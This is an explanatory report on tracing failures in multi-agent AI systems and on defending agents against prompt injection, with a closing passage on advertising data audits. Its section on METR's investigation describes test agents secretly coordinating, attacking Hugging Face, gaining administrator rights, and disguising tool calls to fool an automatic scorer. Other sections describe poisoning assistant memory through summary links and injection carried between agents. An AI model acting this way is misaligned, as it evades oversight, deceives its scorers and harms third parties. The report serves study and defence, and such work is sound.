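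The two versions can give different results. Suppose one agent downloads the wrong file, and a second agent misreads any file it gets. If the download is corrected and the system runs again, the run still fails because the second agent misreads the correct file. Correcting only the misreading leaves the wrong file in place. Neither step is decisive, so this failure has no label. If the later actions are also corrected, the download becomes the decisive error.

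### 184 failed runs

Who&When contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for one question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The remaining system is Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents whose logs run from 5 to 130 steps. The questions require work such as searching the web and reading files, and each has a known answer, so it is clear which runs failed.

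Three experts labelled the logs. They sometimes had to open the websites an agent had visited to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The work took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log. Each expert marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain, and the three discussed those cases until they agreed. The labels are therefore inferred links that rest on expert judgement about what a correction would have changed.

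### Three ways to judge a log

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of having a model find the decisive error:

1. All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
2. Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
3. Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

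The table shows the results for GPT-4o when it was not given the right answer to the question, which a company normally doesn't have either.

| Method | Right agent, algorithm-built systems | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, algorithm-built systems | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
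| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

The paper's headline figures come from different methods: 53.5% for finding the agent with the all-at-once method, and 14.2% for finding the step with the step-by-step method. Both are averages that include runs where the model had the right answer. On the short logs without the right answer, all three methods found the step less often than random guessing would have.

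Reading the whole log at once helps the model identify the agent, because it can compare how all the agents behaved, but it then has trouble picking one step out of a long text. The step-by-step judge looks closely at each step but has to decide before it sees the consequences. In the shoe case, it would reach the measurement agent's division and find it correct.

All three methods did worse on longer logs, and on logs of 93 to 130 steps their accuracy at identifying the decisive step fell close to zero. But each method correctly identified the agent that caused the most Magentic-One failures overall. A company could use that to decide which agent to improve first, even though it could not rely on the result for any single run.

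### Results since then

Training better judges takes more labelled failures than three experts can produce by hand. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated over 2,000 automatically, in two ways. For a failed run, a model given the right answer proposed a correction to each step in turn, and the system reran from that step. The first step whose correction led to success was labelled the decisive error. For a successful run, the software damaged one step, and if the run then failed, that step was the decisive error by construction. The researchers used these runs to train a small model with eight billion parameters.

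One AgenTracer example closely resembles the shoe case. A team of agents had to find the region with the highest infant formula sales in the first quarter of 2024, and it chose the wrong one. An untrained model of the same size attributed the failure to a code execution error at step 6. AgenTracer traced it to step 2, where an agent had fetched a file with the wrong date. The mistake did not become visible in the log until step 11.

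In ReCast, by Jin and colleagues, an open-weight model reads the log, and a small trained network scores each step from the numbers the model computes internally. ReCast selects the highest-scoring step as its answer. The next table compares these systems on Who&When, along with CHIEF, which builds a graph of causes from the log before judging it.

| System | Right agent, algorithm-built systems | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, algorithm-built systems | Right step, Magentic-One |
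|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three 2025 methods, GPT-4o | 51.1% | 53.4% | 16.6% | 8.8% |
| AgenTracer | 63.7% | 63.8% | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| CHIEF, with DeepSeek V4 Flash | not reported | not reported | 39.8% | 24.1% |
| ReCast | not reported | not reported | 45.4% | 33.3% |

The GPT-4o and AgenTracer figures come from judges that were not shown the right answer. In that setting, AgenTracer did not always beat larger general models. Claude Sonnet 4 did better on the logs from algorithm-built systems, finding the right step in 38.8% of them. The Magentic-One column covers only 58 logs, so ReCast's lead over CHIEF there is about five logs.

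Accuracy in identifying the step has roughly tripled since 2025, but the best system still picks the wrong step in more than half of these runs. General models improved less. With the step-by-step method, GPT-5.6 Luna found the right step in 32.0% of the logs from algorithm-built systems and 19.0% of those from Magentic-One. Jin and colleagues tested only three general models, and stronger ones may do better.

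ReCast scored far higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, where it found the right step 91.4% of the time. But it had trained on other runs from that benchmark, and the task was easier, since random guessing found the right step 25.7% of the time. For the original Who&When, it had trained on a separate collection, so its lower scores there are the better guide for a retailer whose agents resemble nothing in the training data. ReCast also returns only a score for each step, so the reviewer still has to work out what went wrong at that step.

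In *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the largest collection, with 9,533 failed runs. They took successful runs and had a model insert mistakes, by altering what an agent read or replacing what it wrote. Their labels give the agent and the type of mistake but not the step. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of agents the judge blamed that were at fault with the share of faulty agents it found, so the scores can't be compared with the accuracies above.

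Models trained on Aegis did much better on artificial failures than on real ones. The best of them scored 76.5 for identifying the agent at fault on Aegis's own test runs but 51.1 on Who&When, where the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.6. Identifying both the agent and the type of mistake was harder, and no model scored above 8.1 for that on Who&When.

### Types of mistake and complete lists

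Aegis takes its types of mistake from MAST, a classification that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, derived from more than 150 failed runs. MAST has 14 types in three groups: problems with the specification, such as an agent departing from its role; misalignment between agents, such as withholding information; and failures to verify the work. AgenTracer reports that the Berkeley group also found failure rates of up to 86.7% in popular multi-agent frameworks.

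The shoe case fits two of these groups. The measurement agent did not mention that the sales covered three days, and nobody checked that the totals matched. A company can use MAST's names for these mistakes to count how often each occurs, but not to determine which one decided the outcome.

TRAIL, another hand-labelled benchmark, marks every error in each trace. Its 148 traces contain 841 errors, an average of nearly six each. *DCFA* (2026) argues that the decisive error is a better target because it is the most useful one to repair. That is reasonable for an engineer with one fix to make, but someone dividing responsibility between companies needs the other errors too.

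### Three corrections to the shoe recommendation

In the shoe case, a correction at any of three points would have reversed the recommendation.

| Point in the run | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feed export | Wait for all five days of sales | 2,000 sales, so video costs $30 a sale |
| Measurement agent | Check which days the file covers and compare matching days | $36,000 for three days, if spending was even, and 1,200 sales, so $30 again |
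| Planning agent | Check the $50 against the retailer's accounts before relying on it | The accounts show 2,000 sales, so $30 |

Search costs $32 a sale, so each correction makes video cheaper than search. The feed export came first, but an ordinary program produced it, and Jin and colleagues count only models' actions as candidates. The label therefore goes to the measurement agent.

Even if everyone's conduct stayed the same, that result could change depending on where the log begins and who uses agents. If the feed operator had an agent prepare the export, and that agent's log were joined to the retailer's, the label would move to the operator's agent. A reviewer who had only the planning agent's log would blame the planning agent.

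The test also depends on deciding first what counts as a mistake. Starting the run on Monday would have reversed the recommendation as well, because the complete file had arrived by then. If starting on Saturday was a mistake, it was the decisive one, because it came before anything the measurement agent did.

Choosing the earliest error is a convention that gives each run one correct answer. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says it chooses the earliest step to match the benchmark's labels, although several steps can pass the test. Some newer benchmarks relax this rule. Who&When Pro accepts more than one answer for some runs, according to *DeFA* (2026). *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scores judges on all the steps that contributed to a failure.

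Responsibility depends on facts that are not steps in the run, which a reviewer finds in contracts, instructions and company rules. The operator may have promised complete figures by Saturday morning or warned customers that sales data arrives two days late. The retailer's developers may never have told the measurement agent to check dates. Someone also decided that one message was enough to move $20,000.

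Fixing the earliest error may not be the best repair either. A feed that arrived on time would prevent this one mistake, while a planning agent that checked surprising figures would also catch errors from other sources.

### How replay misleads

The definition of a decisive error describes a replay, and replays can go wrong in ways that put the blame on the wrong step.

Chance is one cause of wrong attributions. Jin and colleagues note that the same system can produce very different logs for the same task. Suppose that each replay of a failed run has a 20% chance of success even when the correction makes no difference. A reviewer who tries ten such corrections has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of seeing at least one success. Stopping at the first success also makes early steps more likely to be blamed. If the true error is at step 3, the reviewer will wrongly blame step 1 or 2 36% of the time.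 AgenTracer's published labelling procedure tests each step with one replay and stops at the first success, so some of its labels may be due to chance.

Repeating each replay and comparing the results with uncorrected replays from the same point helps separate the correction's effect from chance. Twenty replays of each kind would distinguish a 20% success rate from 90%, but not from 30%. Kong and colleagues reduced random variation by setting the temperature to 0 and fixing the seed when they generated the successful runs used for Aegis. This makes comparisons easier to interpret, but a system that normally runs with more variation could behave differently under its usual settings.

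A model may also have changed or become unavailable since the run. A replay with its successor doesn't show how the original model would have responded. If the successor favours video, the reviewer cannot tell whether the correction or the change of model was responsible.

The data can change in the same way. Suppose on Monday the retailer adds "check that the figures are complete" to the measurement agent's instructions and replays the run with the live feed. The agent reports $30, but this doesn't show that the new instruction worked, because the feed now holds all five days and the old instructions would have given $30 too. A control replay with the original instructions would reveal the problem, because it would not reproduce the original $50. This control should come before any test of a correction.

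### What to keep for a replay

To make a later replay informative, the retailer has to store more than the messages between its agents:

- every file and tool result exactly as the agent received it, including the three-day sales file
- each agent's instructions, its code version and the contents of its memory when the run began
- the dated version of each model, with its temperature and seed
- the date and time of the run, because an agent that asks for "the last five days" a month later will request different days

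Software can then give the agents the stored results in place of live data. This works as long as the agents make the same queries as before, which a corrected agent may not do. The improved measurement agent would query the feed for the date through which its sales were complete. The original never did, so the reviewer has to supply the missing reply. The correction would not have helped if the feed had returned "complete through Friday", and only the operator's own records could show whether it would have.

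Once a provider withdraws a rented model, its customers can't rerun it, whatever they have stored. In the shoe case, anyone with the stored file could still recalculate the cost per sale, since that takes only arithmetic. They would be unable to test only how the planning agent responds to the corrected figure.

### A log of 1,200 agents

Logs in these benchmarks are short compared with what agents can now produce. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how the agents came to act together. For the investigation, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits.

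OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 1,200 of them nevertheless found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators had two main sets of records:

- a copy of the message board, with 1.2 million entries that they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, with their actions and their full stated reasoning

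The transcripts included more of the reasoning than a paying customer normally gets, but they did not record when individual actions happened. METR estimated these times and checked its method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved exact times. The investigators then matched messages on the board with the agents that wrote and read them.

People could not have read all the transcripts. Many were millions of tokens long, and one person reading 300 words a minute would need more than 80 hours to read two million tokens. METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed other agents. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

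These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could check thoroughly. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not make the deception clear. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, where it ran about 5% of the agents involved. METR found no case of the model lying in the analysis but is not confident that its investigators would have noticed one.

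### Gaps and false entries

To measure what was missing, METR drew 100 messages from the board at random and searched its transcripts for the action that posted each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, but most had small gaps, so they recorded a little over 90% of that activity. This test is useful for any set of logs, and it works here because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately.

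Some entries in the transcripts were false. The agents believed an automatic scorer would read the transcripts and looked for ways to alter them. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made a tool call appear to run one command while it ran another. METR saw only small and obvious trials of this, but its search missed some known cases. A recorded link is dependable only if the agent cannot change what the software records, and some of these agents could.

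By 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy, agents had gained administrator rights over the message board's store. METR considers it unlikely that they had altered the board, but could not rule it out. An earlier set of messages was lost because OpenAI had moved to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July, before the main attack. METR had only OpenAI's word on some other points, including that nobody had removed anything from the transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, but METR says this affected nothing important to its conclusions, except in cases it points out.

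METR does not know why many agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July. It did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, because that was outside the agreed scope. One OpenAI researcher said the agents had learned in training to cooperate with other agents in certain cases. This might explain why they followed requests on the board, but METR did not investigate it.

The report also doesn't identify a decisive error, and the definition of one would be hard to apply here. The definition assumes that agents act one at a time, in a single sequence of steps. In this case hundreds acted at once, and METR could order their actions only by estimated times. One agent set up the main message board, and its first message is an obvious candidate, but the group might otherwise have formed on a different board that other agents had started about five hours earlier.

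A replay without that first message could have tested this, but METR had no access to the model that ran about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and barred its own researchers from using it too.

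## Recommendation poisoning: outside content that changes an assistant's advice

Failure attribution looks for a cause within one run, but when an assistant has a memory, the cause may lie in an earlier conversation. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were using links to plant favourable statements about themselves in the memories of AI assistants, a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning.

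### What Microsoft found

The link is usually behind a button for summarising a web page. Clicking it opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in, because most major assistants accept a request as part of a web address. Along with the request for a summary, the text includes an instruction to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend in future. The reader gets the summary and may never notice the added instruction.

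Over 60 days, Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct requests of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries. All came from real businesses rather than hackers, including one that sold security products. The most aggressive requests put whole passages of marketing copy into the assistant's memory. Free software makes such buttons easy to add to a website.

These figures count attempts, and Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked, or how many memories or recommendations changed as a result. Its example of an executive who commits millions to a supplier on poisoned advice is hypothetical. Microsoft reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce earlier behaviour. The count may also miss buttons whose links nobody sent by email. The report is good evidence that companies try this,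 but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

### Why the trace stops at the memory

Suppose an employee of the shoe retailer clicks a summary button on a video platform's blog in August. The assistant saves a note that the platform is a trusted source on video advertising. In October the employee asks where to spend $20,000 on video, and the assistant recommends that platform.

The October trace contains the question, the saved note and the answer. According to Microsoft, an assistant treats such a note as the user's own preference, so a reviewer would probably conclude that the employee had asked the assistant to favour the platform. Replaying the question without the note could show that the note changed the recommendation, but not how it got into the memory. The platform may still be a good choice, but the note is not evidence of that.

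Microsoft's advice only partly helps with tracing. It gives security teams search queries for suspicious links, but these cover at most the past 30 days, so a search in October would miss the August click. It advises users to delete memories they don't recognise, which deletes the evidence unless someone has saved a copy. It also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation, but the explanation would be only a declared link and might not mention the note.

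### What a memory entry has to carry

To get from the October recommendation back to the August click, the reviewer needs five things stored with the note.

| Information | In the retailer's case | What the reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The blog's address and a hash of the text in the link | Find out whose words they were |
| Writer | The assistant, acting on text from a link | See that the employee did not type the request |
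| Time | 12 August, 10:14 | List the recommendations that came afterwards |
| Session | The identifier of the August conversation | Open that conversation's trace |
| Later edits | In September the assistant merged the note with another | Recover the original wording |

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) proposes a memory entry with most of this information. Each entry holds the writer, the time, a hash of the source, a hash of the text the model was reading when it wrote the entry, a trust level, a list of the earlier entries it came from, and a signature. No one can find the August conversation from a hash, so the retailer should add the session's identifier. Deleting an entry adds a signed marker with the reason, and the log keeps proof that the entry existed.

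A full history of each note would let the reviewer trace the recommendation afterwards. Preventing the harm requires software that uses that history while the assistant is working.

### Following trust labels through a run

Information-flow control is an old method in computer security that attaches labels to data and follows them through a program. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied it to agents in a system called Fides. It works in three steps:

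1. Label each input by its source. The manager's request is trusted. A web page is untrusted, because its writer may want to manipulate the agent.
2. Pass the labels on. Anything computed from both trusted and untrusted inputs is untrusted. A model's reply gets the worst label among everything the model read, because the software can't tell which parts the model used.
3. Check the labels before an action. A rule might let an agent move money only if everything behind the decision is trusted. Otherwise the software blocks the transfer or asks a person.

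Ordinary software carries out the check, so an attacker who fools the model still has to get past it.

Labels can also control who may see data. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

Like a record of use in a PROV-AGENT graph, an untrusted label doesn't show that the web page changed the reply.

### How one web page makes five outputs untrusted

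The labels spread because they are applied cautiously. In this example, the retailer's agents read only one web page in two weeks.

| Step | What the agent reads | What it produces | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, step 1 | The retailer's own sales and costs (trusted) | Cost report | Trusted |
| Week 1, step 2 | The retailer's stock list (trusted) and one web page (untrusted) | Market note | Untrusted |
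| Week 1, step 3 | Cost report and market note | Budget proposal | Untrusted |
| Week 1, step 4 | Budget proposal | Saved memory | Untrusted |
| Week 2, step 1 | New sales and costs (trusted) and the saved memory | Cost report | Untrusted |
| Week 2, step 2 | New cost report and stock list | Budget proposal | Untrusted |

Nobody opened a web page in the second week, but the saved memory made both outputs untrusted. From then on, a rule that requires trusted inputs sends every transfer to the manager, and the label no longer helps the manager pick out the risky ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls it label creep and warns that it can make agents unusable. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that people may also stop reading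 what they approve when requests come too often.

Researchers have proposed several ways to stop the spread:

- Hide untrusted text from the model that plans. Fides stores the text under a variable name, which the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. A second model, which has no tools, can read the text and store its answer under another name. The budget proposal would stay trusted, but the planning model could not take the market note into account.
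- Restrict the answer. The planning model can ask the second model a yes-or-no question and see only the reply. Costa and colleagues argue that a rule could accept such a reply, since one word is unlikely to carry a hidden instruction.
- Find out which inputs mattered. Costa and colleagues describe work by Siddiqui and colleagues, who identify the messages that influenced a reply and generate it again from those alone. The new reply then needs only the labels of those messages.
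- Ask a person to vouch for the data. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks, where approving the email once replaces ten separate approvals.
- Use finer labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests grading labels by how much information came from each source, and relaxing them for signed documents from a known author.

Limiting the answer to yes or no does little to protect a recommendation. If the question is whether video is a better buy than search, a deceptive web page can move the $20,000 just by causing a "yes".

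### What Fides could no longer do

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. Attackers hide instructions in the data that the agent reads, a technique called indirect prompt injection. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against Fides with its label checks switched off, and none against Fides with them on. These counts exclude cases that the researchers thought were scored wrongly. The benchmark's own count for Fides with the checks on was three.

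The checks also stopped legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Many of the lost banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. Once the agent had read the file, Fides treated everything after it as untrusted and blocked the payment, as its designers intended. The retailer would lose similar tasks, such as having an agent read an email from an advertising agency and make the budget changes it lists. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o sometimes confused the variable names. With the stronger model o1, Fides completed 68% of the travel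 tasks instead of 41%.

Kolluri and colleagues built a successor, Prudentia, in which the planning model has access to the labels and the rules and can ask a person to vouch for data. With the model o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of the AgentDojo tasks, slightly fewer than Fides at 75.7%. Its completed tasks needed about 19 human decisions in total, compared with 37 for Fides.

### CaMeL and the message between agents

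Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, separates planning from data more strictly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a complete program for the task. A second model, which has no tools, processes outside data. An interpreter runs the program, records what each value came from and checks the rules before every tool call. Outside data can determine which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a step.

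CaMeL labels individual values instead of the whole conversation. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an agent takes the recipient's address for a new message from an untrusted email. The address keeps its untrusted label, while the message's subject and body remain trusted.

The labels can miss the influence of outside content on which branch a program takes. Suppose the program sets the recommendation to "video" and changes it to "search" only if a web page criticises video. If the page praises video, the recommendation stays "video" and may keep its trusted label, even though the outcome depended on the page. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their own system inherits this gap.

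They also found that protecting each agent separately does not protect a group of agents. In one test, a database agent fetched details of job applicants from a database where someone had hidden an instruction. A coordinating agent kept the text away from its own planning model but pasted it into a message to a third agent. The text lost its untrusted label when it passed between the agents, so the third agent's planning model read the whole message as a request from its user and sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

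Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into instructions, which the next agent's planning model can read, and data, which it can't read and which keep their labels. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases per model. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Results without any of these defences varied widely between models, with 36.1% of attacks succeeding against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. They caution that GPT-5.5 might still fall for stronger attacks than those in the benchmark.

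On a second benchmark, with 112 tasks about industrial equipment, using CaMeL on each agent lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most of the failures occurred because the model had to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds a gap in the sales figures can query another source, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allowed for the gap.

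CaMeL's rules also judge each tool call separately. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends them to sequences of actions, which could stop an agent from moving a large sum in many small transfers.

### Whether labels would have stopped the summary button

Fides and CaMeL both treat the user's request as trusted. The summary button puts the company's words into that request, so the note saved in August would start out labeled as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues say their system does not cover attacks through a trusted source, including the user's prompt. To catch this attack, the assistant would have to label text from a link as outside content even though it appears where the user normally types.

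The October answer would also pass. Costa and colleagues designed their checks for tool calls and assume that replies to the user do no harm, but a recommendation is such a reply. Fides does label the reply, so the retailer could show the label to the employee or require a check before the answer appears.

The label also has to stay in the memory between August and October. Ouyang and Hou write that Fides does not keep labels on notes that an agent derives from other material and saves. Signing the notes doesn't solve this, because if the assistant saves a summary of an untrusted note, the summary carries the assistant's own genuine signature.

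MemLineage therefore scores, from 0 to 1, how strongly each earlier entry influenced a new one. The new entry takes the worst label among the entries that score above a threshold. The scores can come from a second model, and they may fall each time the assistant rewrites a note. If the first score is 0.9 and each later one is 0.7 times the last, the fifth is about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, no earlier entry then counts, so the fifth summary becomes trusted by default. Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of 0.10 or lower for chains of this length, but a lower threshold makes labels spread further. Operators can also make entries untrusted by default, but this causes more false alarms.

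In scripted tests, MemLineage stopped all three kinds of attack on memory, while signatures alone stopped one. The test with a real model covered only six banking cases. In a deliberately vulnerable setup, all six attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with MemLineage. In the normal setup, only one attack succeeded without a defence, so the test gives little evidence of how much protection MemLineage adds in ordinary use.

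### A trusted source that is wrong

None of these systems would have caught the late sales feed. The retailer buys its figures from an operator it has reason to trust, so Saturday's file would be labelled trusted. The $50 and the recommendation would inherit that label, and the check would allow the $20,000 transfer. Labelling the feed untrusted would have stopped the transfer, but it would also stop every other transfer based on the feed, even on days when the file is complete.

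A trust label depends on who could have written the data, not on whether the data are right. It helps against a dishonest source only if the retailer has marked that source as untrusted. A trusted publisher's inflated figures would pass, as would an inaccurate audience list from a trusted seller.

Peters-Gill and colleagues saw errors like the retailer's in their equipment tests, with no attacker involved. In several runs, an agent could not get data for the dates or machine requested and returned data for nearby ones instead. The requesting agent was following a prewritten program and could use the substitute without noticing. Adding a label for the dates covered to the trust label would let such a program check the dates, as in the retailer's rule about matching days.

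## Audits of the advertising supply chain: where campaign data cannot be matched

Labelling two files with the dates they cover helps only when both files count the same thing. The figures behind an advertising budget come from several companies, which may record the same impression so differently that nobody can match their files. Auditors have measured how often this happens in programmatic advertising, where software buys impressions one at a time, usually by auction, while a page or video loads.

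### Where an advertising agent gets its data

An agent that plans or buys programmatic advertising may draw on five kinds of data.

| Data | Who produces it | What it holds for one shoe advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Bid log | The demand-side platform | The price it offered and whether the offer won |
| Impression log | The supply-side platform, the publisher's ad server and often a verification firm | When and where the advertisement appeared |
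| Audience segment | A data company, the publisher or the retailer | An entry that puts the viewer among "running enthusiasts" |
| Platform report | The company that sold or placed the advertisement | Its share of the campaign's daily totals |
| Sales attribution | A platform, a measurement company or the retailer | Credit for a later sale |

A log has one line for each bid or impression, while a platform report usually gives totals. A reviewer can add up log lines to check a total but cannot split a total back into impressions.

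Sales attribution also depends on each platform's rule for crediting sales to advertisements. Suppose a customer watches a shoe retailer's video advertisement on Monday, clicks its search advertisement on Wednesday and buys a pair. The video and search platforms may both count the sale. An agent that adds their reports would count two sales where the retailer's accounts show one, even though each platform applied its own rule correctly.

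### Following £100 from advertiser to publisher

In the *Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2020) for ISBA, the trade body for British advertisers, the accountancy firm PwC tried to follow money and impressions through every company between advertiser and publisher. Fifteen advertisers took part, including Tesco, Unilever and British Airways, along with 12 publishers, five demand-side platforms and six supply-side platforms. Together they accounted for about £0.1 billion of Britain's roughly £2 billion programmatic market.

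The data ran from 1 January to 20 March 2020. PwC counted 267 million impressions that these advertisers had bought from these publishers, and could match 31 million (12%) all the way from advertiser to publisher. Those impressions passed through 290 distinct supply chains. On average, each £100 spent on them was divided as follows:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Publisher | £51 |
| Other technology on the buying side, such as ad serving, verification and data | £10 |
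| Demand-side platform | £8 |
| Supply-side platform | £8 |
| Agency | £7 |
| Other technology on the selling side | £1 |
| Nobody PwC could identify | £15 |

The last £15 is a gap between two records of the same impression. The winning bid in the demand-side platform's data often did not match the gross revenue in the supply-side platform's data, even after PwC had allowed for the fees it could see. PwC called the gap the "unknown delta". It ranged from 0% to 86% of spending across supply chains, but was between 2% and 23% in most of them.

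ISBA does not claim to know where the money went, but the possible causes it lists include fees missing from the data, price changes after the auction, currency conversion, reselling between technology companies and PwC's own estimates where data were incomplete. The gap is therefore weak evidence that any company took money improperly. But it shows that an agent that can read only one platform's log could report a different price from the one on the other side of the sale.

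The data also did not match the contracts. Supply-side platforms' fees came to about 14% of publishers' revenue in the data, compared with about 12% in the contracts. The companies may have corrected such differences when they reconciled their accounts, but a log read before then would give the wrong fee.

### Why most impressions had no match

The unmatched 88% matters more for tracing than the 15%, which attracted most of the attention. PwC's *Where does your online advertising spend really go?* describes the difficulty of getting usable data as the real story.

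Problems with access and formats made the study take nine months longer than ISBA had intended, even though the advertisers and publishers wanted to share their data. Much of the delay came from getting permission. As many as four companies had to approve the release of one dataset for one part of one supply chain, and some did not know what approval they needed.

Once PwC had the files, it had to work out whether two lines described the same event. One date format that ISBA gives as an example is 1581900137000, which counts milliseconds since the start of 1970 and means 00:42 on 17 February 2020. Another is 11.01.20, which software with American settings would read as 1 November. The second format also lacks a time, so it cannot identify one impression among the many that a popular site shows in a day.

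Amounts were in pounds and dollars, with two to 19 decimal places. Revenue columns had names such as "net_revenue" and "Seller_revenue_CPM", where CPM means the price per thousand impressions. Software that treated £10 per thousand impressions as £10 per impression would overstate the cost a thousandfold.

Better software could convert most of the companies' data formats, but it could not restore information a company had never kept. Some companies stored a record for each impression, while others stored only totals. The buying side recorded details that the selling side did not, which made it hard to match impressions for a particular campaign. Companies also had different rules for deleting data.

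ISBA advised advertisers to insist that their agency give each client a separate "seat", or account on the demand-side platform, and to make sure that they, as advertisers, could get the logs. The shoe retailer would need both before its buyer agent placed any bids. If the agency put several clients through one seat, the retailer's reviewer might first have to separate the retailer's bids from those of the other clients.

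The sample was also favourable, since all the publishers were prominent. They received only 19% of the advertisers' impressions. The average advertiser appeared on 40,524 websites, most of them outside the premium market. If that 19% covers the same period as the other counts, PwC matched roughly 2% of all the impressions the advertisers bought.

### The second British study

In ISBA and PwC's second study, published in January 2023, the unattributed share of spending fell from 15% to 3%, according to Mi3, an Australian trade publication. Companies had standardised more of their data, improved access to logs and made contracts clearer. *Publishers praise programmatic progress, but now urge scrutiny of the long tail* (McCarthy, 2023) reports that publishers' share of the money also rose.

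Critics quoted by Mi3 point out that the industry still could not match 96% of impressions from end to end. If PwC again calculated the delta only from matched impressions, the improvement applies to only a small part of the market. The companies may have become more open, but the 3% delta could also partly reflect which impressions were easy to match. Both studies concentrated on premium publishers and did not examine the thousands of smaller sites.

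### The American benchmark

The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), ISBA's American counterpart, now measures programmatic spending every quarter. Its *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) matches impression-level logs from demand-side platforms with logs from verification firms, which check whether an ad could be seen and whether a person or a bot loaded it. TAG TrustNet, an industry service built with the technology company Fiducia, does the matching.

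Digiday's *CTV ad costs rose nearly 20% in Q3 after adjusting for quality* gives the latest results, for the third quarter of 2026. They cover 102 marketers, 23.1 billion impressions and $175.5 million.

| Where the money went | Share of spending |
|---|---|
| Impressions that met all the quality criteria | 43.1% |
| Platform fees and other transaction costs | 28.5% |
| Impressions nobody could measure | 19.1% |
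| Impressions that were not viewable | 8.9% |
| Sites made mainly to carry advertising | 0.4% |
| Detected fraud and other invalid traffic | 0.1% |

The 43.1% is not comparable with the 51% in ISBA's first study, because ISBA counted all the money that reached publishers, while the ANA subtracts spending on poor or unmeasurable impressions and leaves out agency, ad-serving and managed-service fees. A better comparison is with the ANA benchmark's other figures, which were 36.0% in 2023, 43.3% in the first quarter of 2026 and 45.1% in the second.

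Even advertisers who pay a supplier need its permission to use its logs in the benchmark. Digiday's *$26.8 billion still wasted in programmatic despite MFA crackdown* reports that only 21 of 39 participants had full access in the second quarter of 2025. By the first quarter of 2026, 66 of 86 had obtained the data and permission to use them. The benchmark's figures therefore come from advertisers who asked for and got their logs, and who probably manage their campaigns more closely than most.

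### How missing measurements become a higher price

Advertisers in the benchmark can judge a channel by its "TrueCPM", the cost of a thousand impressions that meet all the quality criteria. In connected television (advertising on internet-connected TV sets), TrueCPM rose by nearly 20% in the third quarter, from $26.97 to $32.26, while the ordinary price per thousand impressions rose by 2%, from $19.97 to $20.37.

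```
share of impressions that qualify  =  ordinary price / TrueCPM

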